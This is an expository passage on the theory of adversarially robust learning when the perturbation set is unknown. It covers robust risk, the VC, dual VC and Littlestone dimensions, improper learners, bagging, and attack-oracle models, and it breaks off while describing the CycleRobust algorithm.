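# Learning robust predictors when the perturbation set is unknown and only attacks can be observed

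## What does it mean to learn robustly against perturbations nobody has specified?

Adversarially robust learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies how to learn predictors that stay correct when somebody tampers with their inputs. A predictor here is a function that labels every input + or −. For a medical scan, + might mean that the scan shows an abnormality. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a predictor gets it wrong. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, gives two standard examples, invisible noise that misleads an image classifier and small stickers on a traffic sign that mislead a self-driving car. Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, notes that predictors that do very well on clean data can fail drastically on inputs that a person might not be able to tell from the clean ones. Researchers began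 to study the problem intensively around 2013, with image classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, describe its later spread to voice recognition and to the adversarial prompts and jailbreaks that people use against large language models.

Anyone who wants to prove something about robustness has to say which alterations count. The theory does this with a perturbation set U(x), the set of inputs into which an attacker may turn the clean input x. For images the usual choice is a norm ball:

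U(x) = { z : ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ρ }

Here ‖z − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value and ρ is a small radius, so the attacker may change every pixel by up to ρ. The formula is easy to compute with, but it doesn't describe the sets people care about. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, observe that those are sets of "natural" or imperceptible changes, such as all images that the human eye cannot tell apart, and that researchers use simpler sets partly because their training methods need U in explicit form. A photograph moved one pixel to the left looks the same, but wherever a dark edge meets a bright background, some pixel value changes by most of its range, which is far more than ρ. A sticker also changes a few pixels by far more than ρ. Some researchers add translations and rotations to U by hand, but the longer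 list is still a guess, because nobody has a formula for what people fail to notice. The abstract of *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* states more generally that in many real settings it is not plausible that the learner has the exact sets an adversary will use.

### Robust risk and what counts as learning

Let D be a probability distribution over labelled examples (x, y), where x is a clean input and y its true label. The robust risk of a predictor h is the probability that a random example has at least one allowed perturbation that h mislabels:

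R_U(h; D) = Pr over (x, y) ~ D [ there is some z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y ]

If h mislabels even one z in U(x), the whole example counts as an error. If U(x) contains only x itself, robust risk is the ordinary error rate. The definition requires h to give every point in U(x) the same label y as x, so it assumes that perturbations don't change the correct label. If the perturbation sets of a + example and a − example overlap, no predictor can be robustly correct on both.

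The learner is an algorithm that receives m independent examples from D and outputs a predictor, which is compared with a fixed class H of predictors, such as all neural networks with a given architecture. In the realizable setting, some predictor in H has zero robust risk, and the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor whose robust risk is at most ε. In the agnostic setting, H may contain no such predictor, and the learner must come within ε of the smallest robust risk in H. The sample complexity m(ε, δ) is the number of clean labelled examples that suffices, whatever the distribution D. When the learner does not know U, the same algorithm must meet the guarantee for every U. Such a learner also needs a source of information about attacks, and its oracle complexity T(ε, δ) is the number of calls to that source that suffices.

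A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output something else, typically a majority vote. Suppose H consists of the predictors that label one interval of the number line + and everything else −. The majority vote of three such predictors, with intervals from 1 to 10, from 1 to 3 and from 8 to 10, labels two separate stretches +, from 1 to 3 and from 8 to 10, so it is not in H. Being able to output a predictor outside H is a convenience in ordinary learning but can be necessary in robust learning. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) cites a 2019 result that no proper learner can robustly learn some very simple classes, even if it knows U.

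The most obvious way to learn robustly is to use a robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM), which picks the predictor in H that makes the fewest robust errors on the training sample. A predictor makes a robust error on (x, y) if it mislabels any z in U(x), but without U, RERM has no list of inputs to check.

### A hidden cut among 1,024 points

A small example shows how much goes missing with U. Line up 1,024 points and number them from 1 to 1,024. The class H contains one predictor for every cut position c from 1 to 1,024. The predictor "cut c" labels points 1 to c with + and all later points with −. (Cut 1,024 labels everything +.)

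The clean data are as plain as they could be. With probability one half an example is point 1 with label +, and with probability one half it is point 1,024 with label −. The perturbations depend on a hidden cut c somewhere between 1 and 1,023:

U(1) = { 1, …, c } and U(1,024) = { c + 1, …, 1,024 }

The attacker may move the first point anywhere up to the hidden cut, and the last point anywhere beyond it. For example, a film might morph a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog in 1,024 frames. The learner has seen the first and last frames, and the attacker may show any frame in between. The correct label changes from cat to dog at the frame where human viewers start to see a dog, and there is no formula for finding that frame.

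The setting is realizable because the hidden predictor, "cut c", makes no robust error. The two perturbation sets together cover all 1,024 points, so a predictor that differs from "cut c" at even one point mislabels a perturbation of point 1 or of point 1,024. Each of those examples has probability 1/2, so every predictor other than "cut c" has robust risk of at least 1/2, whether or not it belongs to H.

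The training samples look the same whether the hidden cut c is 300 or 700. In both cases they are copies of (1, +) and (1,024, −) in random order. Yet point 500 should be labeled − if the cut is 300, because it is then a disguised version of the last point, and + if the cut is 700, because it is then a disguised version of the first. A learner that sees only clean samples cannot distinguish the two cases, so it will fail in at least one of them. For a cut chosen uniformly at random from the 1,023 possible positions, such a learner succeeds with probability at most 1/1,023. Randomizing the algorithm or adding data does not help, and neither would knowing D perfectly, because D does not depend on c. Montasser and colleagues built this construction to prove that learners with access to attacks need many of them, but it also shows that clean examples carry no information about what an attacker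 may do to them.

### Three kinds of access to the attacks

If clean samples provide too little information and an explicit U is too much to ask for, the learner needs some other source of information about U. Montasser and colleagues' main question is whether robust learning algorithms can work without explicit knowledge of U, and what reasonable access to U, or interaction with it, they could rely on instead.

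The question came from both the group's earlier theory and engineering practice. In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed how to learn robustly any class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and in 2020 they built robust learners out of non-robust ones, but both algorithms used U explicitly. In his thesis, Montasser presents the 2021 work as a direction that emerged from these results and describes it as the start of a search for the "right" model of access. In practice, the most successful defence is adversarial training, which does not use a description of U. It calls an attack program, adds the altered inputs it finds to the training data, and continues training. A common choice of program is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the predictor's gradient to search for an input that the predictor gets wrong. When the 2021 paper appeared, no theorem guaranteed that the resulting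 predictors would withstand future attacks, even by the same program, and experiments with deep networks had shown that they often do not. A theory that starts from attack programs would be closer to how engineers work. It would also let someone who wanted robustness to a new kind of perturbation write a new attack without changing the training algorithm.

The paper proposes three kinds of access.

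| Access | What the learner submits | What it gets back | What it must achieve (realizable case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect attack oracle, during training | A predictor g and a labelled example (x, y) | Some z in U(x) that g mislabels, or a correct assertion that none exists | Robust risk at most ε |
| Imperfect attacker, during training | A predictor g and a labelled example (x, y) | One altered input, which g may or may not mislabel | At most ε probability that the same attacker fools the final predictor on a fresh example |
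| Live attacker, after release | The predictor currently in use | The altered input z, and then the true label y | A bound on the total number of successful attacks |

The perfect attack oracle is the strongest of these. The learner may query it about any predictor, inside or outside H, and any labelled example, including those not in the training sample. The paper assumes that the oracle behaves as a fixed function, so the same query always gets the same answer. In the example with the cuts, suppose that the hidden cut is 700 and the learner submits cut 500 with (1, +). The oracle returns some point between 501 and 700, which shows that the hidden cut lies at that point or later. If the learner submits cut 500 with (1,024, −), the oracle certifies it, because cut 500 gives every point from 701 onwards the label −. This certificate rules out every hidden cut below 500.

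Such an oracle is an idealization. Whoever programs it has to build U into it, and its exhaustive search is generally intractable even for simple sets U. For a set like "images indistinguishable to the human eye", one can only program approximations to a perfect oracle. The model still moves the description of U out of the learning algorithm and into a separate component.

The imperfect attacker gives up the certificate. It is a program A, possibly randomized, that takes a predictor and an example and returns an altered input. PGD fits this description. When A fails to fool the predictor, the learner cannot tell whether the predictor is robust there or A missed something, and the goal shrinks accordingly. In place of robust risk the learner has to control

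err_A(h; D) = Pr [ h(A(h, (x, y))) ≠ y ]

where the probability covers both the random example and A's own randomness. The difference can be large. Suppose the hidden cut is 700, but the attacker at hand never moves the first point beyond 600. Cut 600 then has zero error against this attacker. Its robust risk is 1/2, since a more diligent attacker would move the first point to 650 and win every time that point came up. There is a further subtlety in the formula: h appears in it twice, once as the predictor under test and once as an input to A. How hard A hits depends on what it is attacking, so a guarantee about err_A does not follow from the usual arguments about fixed test data.

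With a live attacker, the learner trains a predictor on a sample, deploys it, and keeps learning after release. In each round, the attacker draws a fresh example (x, y) from D, looks at the current predictor, and shows the learner some z from U(x). The learner predicts a label for z without seeing x, then finds out y. The attack succeeds if the prediction is wrong. The learner may change its predictor after each round, and the aim is to bound the number of successful attacks over an unlimited number of rounds. The attacker need not be perfect and may change its methods. Montasser and colleagues think this model is realistic when a predictor runs in the cloud or a company can push updates to devices, provided that someone can recognize an attack in hindsight. Ashkezari studies a harsher game in which the adversary chooses the clean examples too, instead of drawing them from a distribution,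 but the learner knows U or a finite list of candidates for it.

### Four ways to measure a class

How many examples, calls or attacks the learner needs depends on how rich H is. Learning theory has several measures of richness, and the cut example was chosen because they give very different values for it.

The VC dimension, vc(H) or d, is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. For cuts it is 1. A single point can take either label, since cut 499 labels point 500 − and cut 500 labels it +. But with two points, no cut labels the earlier one − and the later one +, so one of the four patterns is always missing. In ordinary learning, where inputs are drawn at random from a distribution, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d. For robust learning with a known U, Montasser and Hanneke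 and Shaeiri proved in 2026 that a number of examples proportional to d is enough in the realizable setting, whatever U is. For some sets U, substantially fewer are enough, and a finite VC dimension is not necessary, as Ashkezari notes.

The dual VC dimension, d*, swaps the roles of predictors and points. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) defines it as the largest n for which H contains n predictors that produce all 2^n patterns of labels as the input varies. For cuts, d* is also 1, because an earlier cut never labels a point + that a later cut labels −. Three predictors and eight points are enough to make the two dimensions differ, if each point receives a different one of the eight patterns of three labels. The predictors then produce every pattern, so d* = 3, but labelling two points in all four ways would take at least four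 predictors, so d = 1.

This small class has the largest dual VC dimension d* that its VC dimension d allows. Assouad showed that d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1 for any class. Suppose instead that there were 2^(d+1) predictors for which every pattern of labels was produced by some point. We could assign each predictor a different string of d + 1 signs. For each position in the string, there would be a point that every predictor labels with the sign in that position of its own string. The predictors would then label these d + 1 points in every possible way, so the VC dimension would be larger than d. For many natural classes the two dimensions are close, and Montasser notes that they are equal for halfspaces, the predictors that split space with a flat boundary. The dual dimension matters whenever an algorithm samples predictors where it would usually sample points, for example to replace a vote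 among very many predictors with a vote among a few.

The Littlestone dimension, lit(H), measures how many mistakes an opponent can force a learner to make. It is defined using a mistake tree, a complete binary tree with a point at every internal node and two edges below it, one labelled + and one labelled −. The class H shatters the tree if every path from the root to a leaf agrees with some predictor in H, and lit(H) is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters. For example, suppose H consists of the four cuts on four points, and the tree has point 3 at the root. If point 3 is labelled +, cuts 3 and 4 remain, and point 4 separates them. If it is labelled −, cuts 1 and 2 remain, and point 2 separates them. H therefore shatters this tree, which has depth 2. With 1,024 cuts, the same halving gives a tree of depth 10, so the dimension is at least 10. It cannot be 11, because a tree of depth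 11 has 2,048 paths, and each path needs its own predictor, since any two paths disagree about the label of the point where they split. So this class has lit(H) = 10, while vc(H) = 1.

The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension. If H can label k points in every possible way, then putting the first point at the root, the second at both nodes of the next level, and so on gives a tree that H shatters, as *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) records. But the VC dimension puts no upper bound on the Littlestone dimension. If we replace the 1,024 points with all the real numbers between 0 and 1, the VC dimension of the cuts is still 1, but there is always another cut between any two, so the halving never has to stop and the Littlestone dimension is infinite. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) gives the full proof. Linear classifiers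 on real-valued data also have infinite Littlestone dimension unless the data keep a minimum distance from the boundary, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). For this reason, researchers often find the Littlestone dimension discouraging. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) attributes the contrast to the source of the inputs, since the VC dimension governs a learner's mistakes on random inputs and the Littlestone dimension governs its mistakes on inputs an adversary chooses.

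Last comes the threshold dimension, the largest k for which H contains k predictors that behave like cut points on k ordered inputs. More exactly, there must be predictors h₁, …, h_k and points x₁, …, x_k such that the i-th predictor labels the j-th point + exactly when j ≤ i. The cut class is its own best example, with threshold dimension 1,024. The measure is useful because it finds a copy of the hidden-cut problem inside classes that look nothing like a row of points. It is tied to the Littlestone dimension, though loosely. Hatami and Lalov (2026), in *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual*, state the relation as

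⌊log₂ lit(H)⌋ ≤ threshold dimension ≤ 2^(lit(H)+1) − 1

for every class whose Littlestone dimension is positive and finite. The right-hand inequality comes from the halving argument: k cuts always yield a mistake tree of depth ⌊log₂ k⌋. Montasser and colleagues give the upper limit as 2^lit(H), which is slightly too small. Three cuts on three points have Littlestone dimension 1, since a tree of depth 2 would need four predictors, and their threshold dimension is 3. The slip does no damage to their results, which rest on the left-hand inequality.

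### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

The quantity lit(H) is defined using trees, but it is important because of a game between an online learner and an opponent. The opponent presents points one at a time, choosing them to cause as many mistakes as possible. The learner predicts a label for each point, finds out the true label, and may then change its predictor. Some predictor in H agrees with all the true labels, but the learner does not know which.

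An opponent can force any deterministic learner to make lit(H) mistakes. The opponent takes the deepest tree that H shatters and presents the point at the root. Whatever label the learner predicts, the opponent declares the other one true, follows the corresponding edge and presents the next point. The learner makes one mistake at each level, and because H shatters the tree, some predictor in H agrees with every label the opponent has declared.

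Nick Littlestone showed in 1988 that a learner using the Standard Optimal Algorithm need not do worse than this. The algorithm keeps a version space V, the set of predictors in H that agree with all the labels so far. When a point x arrives, it splits V into the predictors that label x with + and those that label it with −, and predicts the label of the part with the larger Littlestone dimension. When the true label arrives, it keeps only the part that matches.

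This algorithm makes at most lit(H) mistakes. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) gives the proof in a form that covers more than two labels. Let k be the Littlestone dimension of V just before a mistake. The two parts of V cannot both have dimension k, because each would then shatter a tree of depth k, and joining these trees under a new root marked x would give a tree of depth k + 1 that V shatters, contradicting the definition of k. So the part with the smaller dimension has dimension at most k − 1. The algorithm predicted the label of the other part and was wrong, so it now keeps the part with the smaller dimension. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension of V by at least one. The dimension starts at lit(H) and cannot fall below zero, because the predictor that agrees with all the labels always stays in V.

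On the 1,024 cuts, the algorithm works like a binary search. A set of N neighbouring cuts has Littlestone dimension ⌊log₂ N⌋. If the first point to arrive is point 300, then 725 cuts label it + and 299 label it −, and these sets have dimensions 9 and 8. The algorithm predicts +, the label with the higher dimension. If that is wrong, 299 cuts are left and the dimension drops from 10 to 8. To force all ten mistakes, an opponent has to split the remaining cuts exactly in half every time.

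A conservative version of the algorithm changes V only after a mistake. The proof uses nothing from the rounds it gets right, so the bound stays the same. The bound does not account for computation, and the algorithm must compute the Littlestone dimension of one subclass after another. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* warns that this can take a great deal of computation for general classes, though for cuts it only requires counting.

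The mistake bound holds however the points are chosen, so it applies even when an attacker chooses them, although the theory was not designed with adversarial examples in mind. In the realizable setting, a single predictor in H labels every z in U(x) with the label y of the clean input x. If the learner records each altered input that fooled it as a pair (z, y), that predictor agrees with every recorded pair. The Standard Optimal Algorithm requires nothing more of its data, so the learner never has to see U.

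## How many examples are needed when the perturbations are known?

A learner that knows U needs few examples to solve the problem with 1,024 points. RERM returns the hidden cut once the sample contains both point 1 and point 1,024. The chance that m examples include only one of the two points is 2^(1−m), or 1 in 512 for ten examples, regardless of the length of the row.

A learner that knows U can run RERM on any class. RERM's ordinary counterpart, the empirical risk minimizer (ERM), returns the predictor in H with the fewest ordinary errors on the sample. In the realizable setting, ERM needs about (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples, and the best ordinary learners need about d/ε. Researchers took from 2019 to 2026 to find out whether robust learning can match this.

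### A class that defeats every proper learner

In 2019 the standard approach was RERM. Its proofs relied on uniform convergence, which means that the robust error rate on the sample is close to the robust risk for every predictor in H at once. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 where uniform convergence fails so badly that no proper learner works.

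Suppose there are 300 clean images, all labeled +, whose perturbation sets do not overlap, such as ordinary balls around the images. Each predictor in H has 100 weak images. It labels one altered version of each weak image − and everything else +. H contains one predictor for every choice of 100 weak images out of the 300, and no two predictors label the same input −. H therefore has VC dimension 1. To label two inputs in all four ways, H would need one predictor that labels both − and another that labels only the first −, but then two predictors would label the first input −.

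Now let D be uniform over 200 of the 300 images. The predictor whose weak images are the other 100 has zero robust risk, so the setting is realizable. Suppose the learner draws 100 examples and is given H and U, but not which of the remaining images belong to D. At least 200 images are outside the sample, and at least half of them belong to D. A proper learner must output a predictor with 100 weak images. Even if all of these are outside the sample, on average at least 50 will belong to D, so the average robust risk is at least 50/200, or 1/4. This bound also applies to RERM, even though it always finds a predictor with no robust errors on the sample.

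The construction works for any sample size m, with 3m images in place of 300. Montasser and colleagues then combined the classes for all m into one class, still of VC dimension 1, that no proper learner can learn, however many examples it is given.

An improper learner can succeed on the 300 images by taking the majority vote of any three different predictors. No two predictors mislabel the same input, so the vote correctly labels every input +. The vote is not in H, because every predictor in H has weak images.

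The failure depends on large perturbation sets, because each predictor must have its own altered versions that it mislabels. Montasser cites a result of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour that if no set has more than k members, a single run of RERM is enough with roughly d·log(k)/ε examples. The 2019 construction implies that a proper learner sometimes needs the log k factor.

### Rebuilding a vote from a few examples

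Montasser and colleagues proved in the same paper that improper learners can robustly learn every class with finite VC dimension, whatever U is. Their algorithm runs RERM many times and combines the resulting predictors by boosting, which turns predictors of modest accuracy into an accurate vote.

The learner first runs RERM on every group of about d training examples and collects the resulting predictors. It then lists all perturbations of all training examples, treating two perturbations as one if every predictor in the collection labels them alike, so the list is finite even when U(x) is infinite. Boosting gives each perturbation on the list a weight. In each round, some predictor in the collection has a weighted error below 1/3, because about d examples are enough to reach that error in ordinary learning. The algorithm adds this predictor to the vote and lowers the weight of the perturbations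 it labels correctly. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen predictors label each perturbation on the list correctly. The learner can keep only O(d*) of them, meaning at most a constant times d*, while changing this share by less than 1/18 at every input, so a majority still gives the right label.

The vote now makes no robust errors on the training sample, but neither did RERM on the 300 images. The guarantee for new examples comes from sample compression. Each voter is the output of RERM on about d examples, so anyone who has the right k = O(d·d*) training examples can rebuild the whole vote. For a fixed choice of k examples, the other m − k serve as a fresh test, and a predictor with robust risk above ε passes it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). There are at most m^k choices, so the probability that any bad vote slips through is at most m^k (1 − ε)^(m−k). Making this smaller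 than δ takes

m = O( (d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ) )

examples. The weak point of this bound is d*. It can grow exponentially with d, and for d = 10 the product d·d* can reach 20,470. The algorithm is also hopelessly slow, with about m^d runs of RERM and on the order of m^(d·d*) steps to maintain the weights. Montasser and colleagues left open whether a number of examples linear in d would do.

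### Starting from an ordinary learner

RERM is a strong requirement, since engineers have many programs for ordinary learning but few for exact robust minimization. A year later, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) showed in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* how to build a robust learner using any ordinary learner A for the class as a black box.

Their algorithm uses boosting twice. The inner loop takes a small set of training examples, replaces each with all its perturbations, and boosts A on the enlarged set until a vote labels every perturbation correctly. This vote does the job of RERM. The outer loop then boosts these votes much as the 2019 algorithm boosts RERM. Each loop takes a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the enlarged set's size, so the number of calls to A is

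O( (log m + log |U|)² + log(1/δ) )

where |U| is the largest number of perturbations of any one input. The number of examples does not depend on |U|, though it grows with d·(d*)², up to logarithms, where d and d* now refer to the class of predictors that A may output.

Some dependence on |U| is unavoidable. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) proves a lower bound of log |U| / log(2/ε) calls to A, even if A's outputs come from a class of VC dimension 1, provided that the training sample has at most |U|⁹/8 examples. In the proof, A has a sequence of predictors, each of which misclassifies about an ε/2 fraction of the perturbations that the previous one misclassified. When the algorithm submits a distribution, A returns the first predictor in the sequence whose error on it is at most ε. The algorithm has no information about which perturbations are still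 misclassified, so it cannot concentrate its distributions on them, and it may advance only one step per call. After t steps, about (ε/2)^t · |U| perturbations of an example are still misclassified, and this number must fall below 1. With |U| = 2^20 and ε = 1/8, that takes five calls.

The upper bound on the number of calls grows with the square of log |U| and the lower bound only linearly in log |U|, so the exact number needed is an open question. Even the upper bound is tolerable, because log |U| is the number of bits needed to write down one perturbation. Running time is a bigger problem because an algorithm that lists all perturbations needs time and memory proportional to |U|. Montasser and colleagues suggest replacing the list with a procedure that samples from U(x) according to given weights.

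*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studied robust learning for classes that admit query-efficient attacks, in which the attacker needs to query a predictor for only a few labels.

### A vote among bootstrap samples

In August 2026, Montasser removed d* from the number of examples with an algorithm much simpler than the one from 2019. It combines RERM with bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. A bootstrap sample is a random draw with replacement from the training examples, so it contains some of them several times and omits others. The learner draws N = O(d* + log(1/δ)) bootstrap samples, runs RERM on each, and outputs the majority vote. (Each bootstrap sample has t draws from the first t training examples, with t chosen at random between m/4 and m − 1. This detail only serves to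 make the guarantee hold with high probability.) In the realizable setting, the robust risk of the vote is

O( d/m + log(1/δ)/m )

with probability at least 1 − δ, so a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε is enough.

A vote can succeed where each of its members may fail, because an attacker who could fool one predictor with a perturbation chosen for it must now find a single perturbation that half of the voters mislabel. Suppose first that the attacker must fix one perturbation φ(x) for every clean input x before the learner draws its sample. The learner then faces an ordinary learning problem with inputs φ(x) and VC dimension at most d, and RERM makes no errors on its sample. Let p(x) be the probability, over random samples, that RERM's output mislabels φ(x). By a known theorem about ordinary learning, the average of p(x)² over clean examples is at most a constant times d/m.

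The bound holds for every φ, including the one that maps each x to the perturbation that the largest share of minimizers mislabel. This φ depends on the distribution of minimizers, not on any one sample. So the share of clean examples with a perturbation that at least half of the minimizers mislabel is also O(d/m). The argument fails for a single minimizer, because the attacker picks φ after seeing the predictor.

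A learner has only one sample, not a distribution of samples, so Montasser applies the argument to bootstrap samples drawn from it. A bootstrap sample omits any given training example with probability at least 1/e, about 37%, and the minimizers trained without that example show how the vote would do on a new one. The vote over all possible bootstrap samples is too large to compute, but O(d*) random members approximate it closely enough at every input. So d* still determines how many times the learner runs RERM, but no longer how many examples it needs. The runs are independent, so the learner can do them in parallel, unlike the rounds of boosting.

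### Binomial bagging and its counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same rate independently and published it in September 2026. In their version, binomial bagging, the learner keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples it kept. The exact algorithm runs RERM on each of the 2^m subsets A of the sample and takes a vote over the resulting predictors h_A.

The proof uses a leave-one-out test. Given m examples on which some predictor in H makes no robust error, the test removes each example i in turn, runs binomial bagging on the rest, and checks whether the resulting vote makes a robust error on (x_i, y_i). Let q be the number of examples for which it does. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60d, however large m is.

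Each failed example has a witness, a perturbation z_i in U(x_i) that the vote trained without example i mislabels. Fix one witness for each. The first step is to count the pairs of a subset A and a failed example i for which h_A mislabels z_i. Of the 2^m subsets, 2^(m−1) omit example i. These are the voters in the test for i, and since the vote is wrong at z_i, at least half of them are wrong there. So each failed example contributes at least 2^(m−2) pairs, and the total is at least

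q · 2^m / 4

Averaged over all 2^m subsets, the resulting predictor mislabels at least q/4 of the q witnesses. We call a subset bad if its predictor mislabels at least q/5 of them. No predictor can mislabel more than q witnesses, so if a share s of the subsets is bad, the average is at most s·q + (1 − s)·q/5. For this to reach q/4, s must be at least 1/16, so at least 2^m/16 subsets are bad.

The second step uses the VC dimension. Each predictor has an error pattern, the set of witnesses it mislabels. If the class has VC dimension d, Sauer's lemma bounds the number M of different error patterns by (e·q/d)^d when q is at least d. The bad subsets lead to at most M patterns, so at least 2^m/(16M) of them lead to the same pattern, which contains at least q/5 errors.

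But few subsets can produce the same large pattern. If A contains example i, then h_A is robustly correct on x_i, because RERM makes no robust errors on the examples it receives, and so h_A labels the witness z_i correctly. A subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit every example whose witness the pattern marks as an error. That fixes at least q/5 examples as absent, which leaves at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets. Putting the two counts together,

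2^m / (16M) ≤ 2^(m − q/5), and so 2^(q/5) ≤ 16M ≤ 16 (e·q/d)^d

The inequality bounds q because its left side grows exponentially in q and its right side only polynomially. With x = q/d, it requires 2^(x/5) ≤ 16·e·x. At x = 60 the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, and the left side grows faster from there on. The inequality therefore fails for all x ≥ 60, so q ≤ 60d.

This bounds the risk because a new example from D has the same distribution as a training example that the learner left out. The average robust risk after m − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/m. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri run the algorithm on the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1 and take a majority vote of the resulting predictors. Wherever the vote makes a robust error, at least half of the predictors do too, so its robust risk is at most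 twice their average.

The counting argument also shows that a proper learner is enough for some classes. Suppose there is a number k such that, for any vote among members of H, some member agrees with the vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the voters dissent. The learner can then output that member. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that the number of examples needed grows with k·d·log k, even with perturbations. No such k exists for the class that no proper learner can learn, because a vote can be free of weak images even though every member has some.

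### The agnostic setting and the limits of optimality

If no predictor in H is fully robust, RERM may make errors even on examples it received, and the second step of the proof fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare h_A's errors on the examples in a subset A with its errors on the omitted examples. On A, h_A makes no more errors than the best predictor for the whole sample, and a random subset contains half of that predictor's errors on average. A standard VC argument limits how many more errors h_A can make on the omitted examples.

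The algorithm changes as well. A majority is too crude a rule here, so the learner records what share of the minimizers label an input +, averages these shares over several initial stretches of the sample, and uses held-out examples to choose the share above which it predicts +. If R* is the smallest robust risk in H, the result has robust risk at most

R* + C · ( √( R*·(d + log(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / m )

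for a constant C. A number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is always enough, and when R* = 0 the formula gives the realizable rate. Montasser also has an agnostic result, which follows from the 2019 reduction of agnostic to realizable learning, but it loses a factor of log² m.

| Work | Examples needed in the realizable case, apart from the term log(1/δ)/ε | Procedure the learner calls | Number of calls |
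|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | (d·d*/ε) · log(d·d*/ε) | RERM | about m^d |
| Montasser and colleagues, 2020 | d·(d*)²/ε, times logarithms | Any ordinary learner | (log m + log \|U\|)² + log(1/δ) |
| Montasser, 2026 | d/ε | RERM | d* + log(1/δ) |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026 | d/ε | RERM | exponential in m if exact; d* + log(m/δ) for each stretch if approximate |

All entries omit constant factors. No rate better than those in the last two rows can hold for every U, because when U(x) contains only x, robust learning is ordinary learning, which needs that many examples. So when U is known, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

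The rate d/ε describes the hardest distribution for a class. On an easier distribution, an ordinary learner can need far fewer than d/ε examples, and a robust learner may be unable to match it. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues described mixtures of two Gaussian distributions in n dimensions for which an ordinary learner needs a constant number of examples and a robust learner needs at least about √n / log n. This doesn't contradict the d/ε rate, because linear classifiers in n dimensions have a VC dimension of about n, which makes d/ε larger than that lower bound.

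For a particular U, however, d/ε can be far larger than the number of examples needed. In an extreme example from the 2019 paper, H contains all predictors on an infinite set and the attacker may turn any input into any other. The VC dimension is infinite, but the only predictors worth considering are the two constant ones, and one example is enough to tell which is right.

### Why the learner may need d* minimizers

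In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three ERMs achieves the optimal rate. Montasser proves that nothing similar holds for robust learning. For every d and every sample size m, there are classes with VC dimension d and dual VC dimension d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that calls RERM at most d* − 1 times can have robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

The case d = 1 illustrates the idea. Here d* = 3 and the learner gets two calls. Number the predictors in H from 1 to K, where K is very large. For each i, there is an input a_i that predictor i labels − and all others label +, and an input b_i that predictor i labels + and all others label −. One predictor, the target, has zero robust risk, but so many predictors fit the sample that RERM will almost certainly return others.

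Suppose it returns predictors 1 and 2. Predictor 1 labels both a_1 and b_2 −, and predictor 2 labels both +, but the target labels a_1 + and b_2 −. The inputs are unnamed, so the learner cannot tell which one is a_1 and can only guess, however it combines the two predictors. Adding a third predictor that labels a_1 + and b_2 − makes the majority vote correct on both inputs.

For larger d, if the learner holds at most d* − 1 predictors, there is always a pair of inputs for which every predictor gives both inputs the same label while the target gives them different labels. More data do not help, because H has many separate copies of this arrangement, each with the inputs in its own hidden order, and a test example almost certainly comes from a copy that is missing from the sample.

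### What the minimizer takes for granted

Without U, a learner can run neither RERM nor the 2020 reduction, which builds its own minimizer from the full list of perturbations. Bagging an ordinary ERM does not help, because its cuts on the 1,024 points are arbitrary and a vote among a thousand of them produces another arbitrary cut.

An attack oracle can supply the missing information, but an ordinary learner may use it poorly. Montasser and colleagues found in 2020 that an algorithm with a perfect attack oracle and a black-box ERM sometimes needs at least |U| oracle calls, even if the VC dimension is 1. Montasser notes that when a learner can build a robust minimizer from attacks with fewer oracle calls, bagging reduces how many times it must do so.

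The lower bound of d* applies to calls to the minimizer, not to calls to an attack oracle. In Montasser's construction, the learner knows U but not which of many classes H is, and it learns about H only from the predictors that RERM returns. A learner with an attack oracle instead knows H, can search it freely, and uses the oracle to learn about U. A minimum number of RERM runs does not translate into a minimum number of attacks, because one run may take many attacks to simulate, and an attack returns a single altered input while RERM returns a whole predictor.

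## How does a perfect attack oracle turn an online learner into a robust one?

An online learner improves by making mistakes, and a perfect attack oracle finds them on demand. Montasser and colleagues combine the two in CycleRobust, the simplest algorithm in their 2021 paper. It takes m labelled examples, an online learner such as the Standard Optimal Algorithm, and a perfect attack oracle for the unknown perturbation set U.

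1. Start the online learner without any data, and let ĥ be its current predictor.
2. Go through the training examples in order, and submit ĥ to the oracle with each example (xᵢ, yᵢ).
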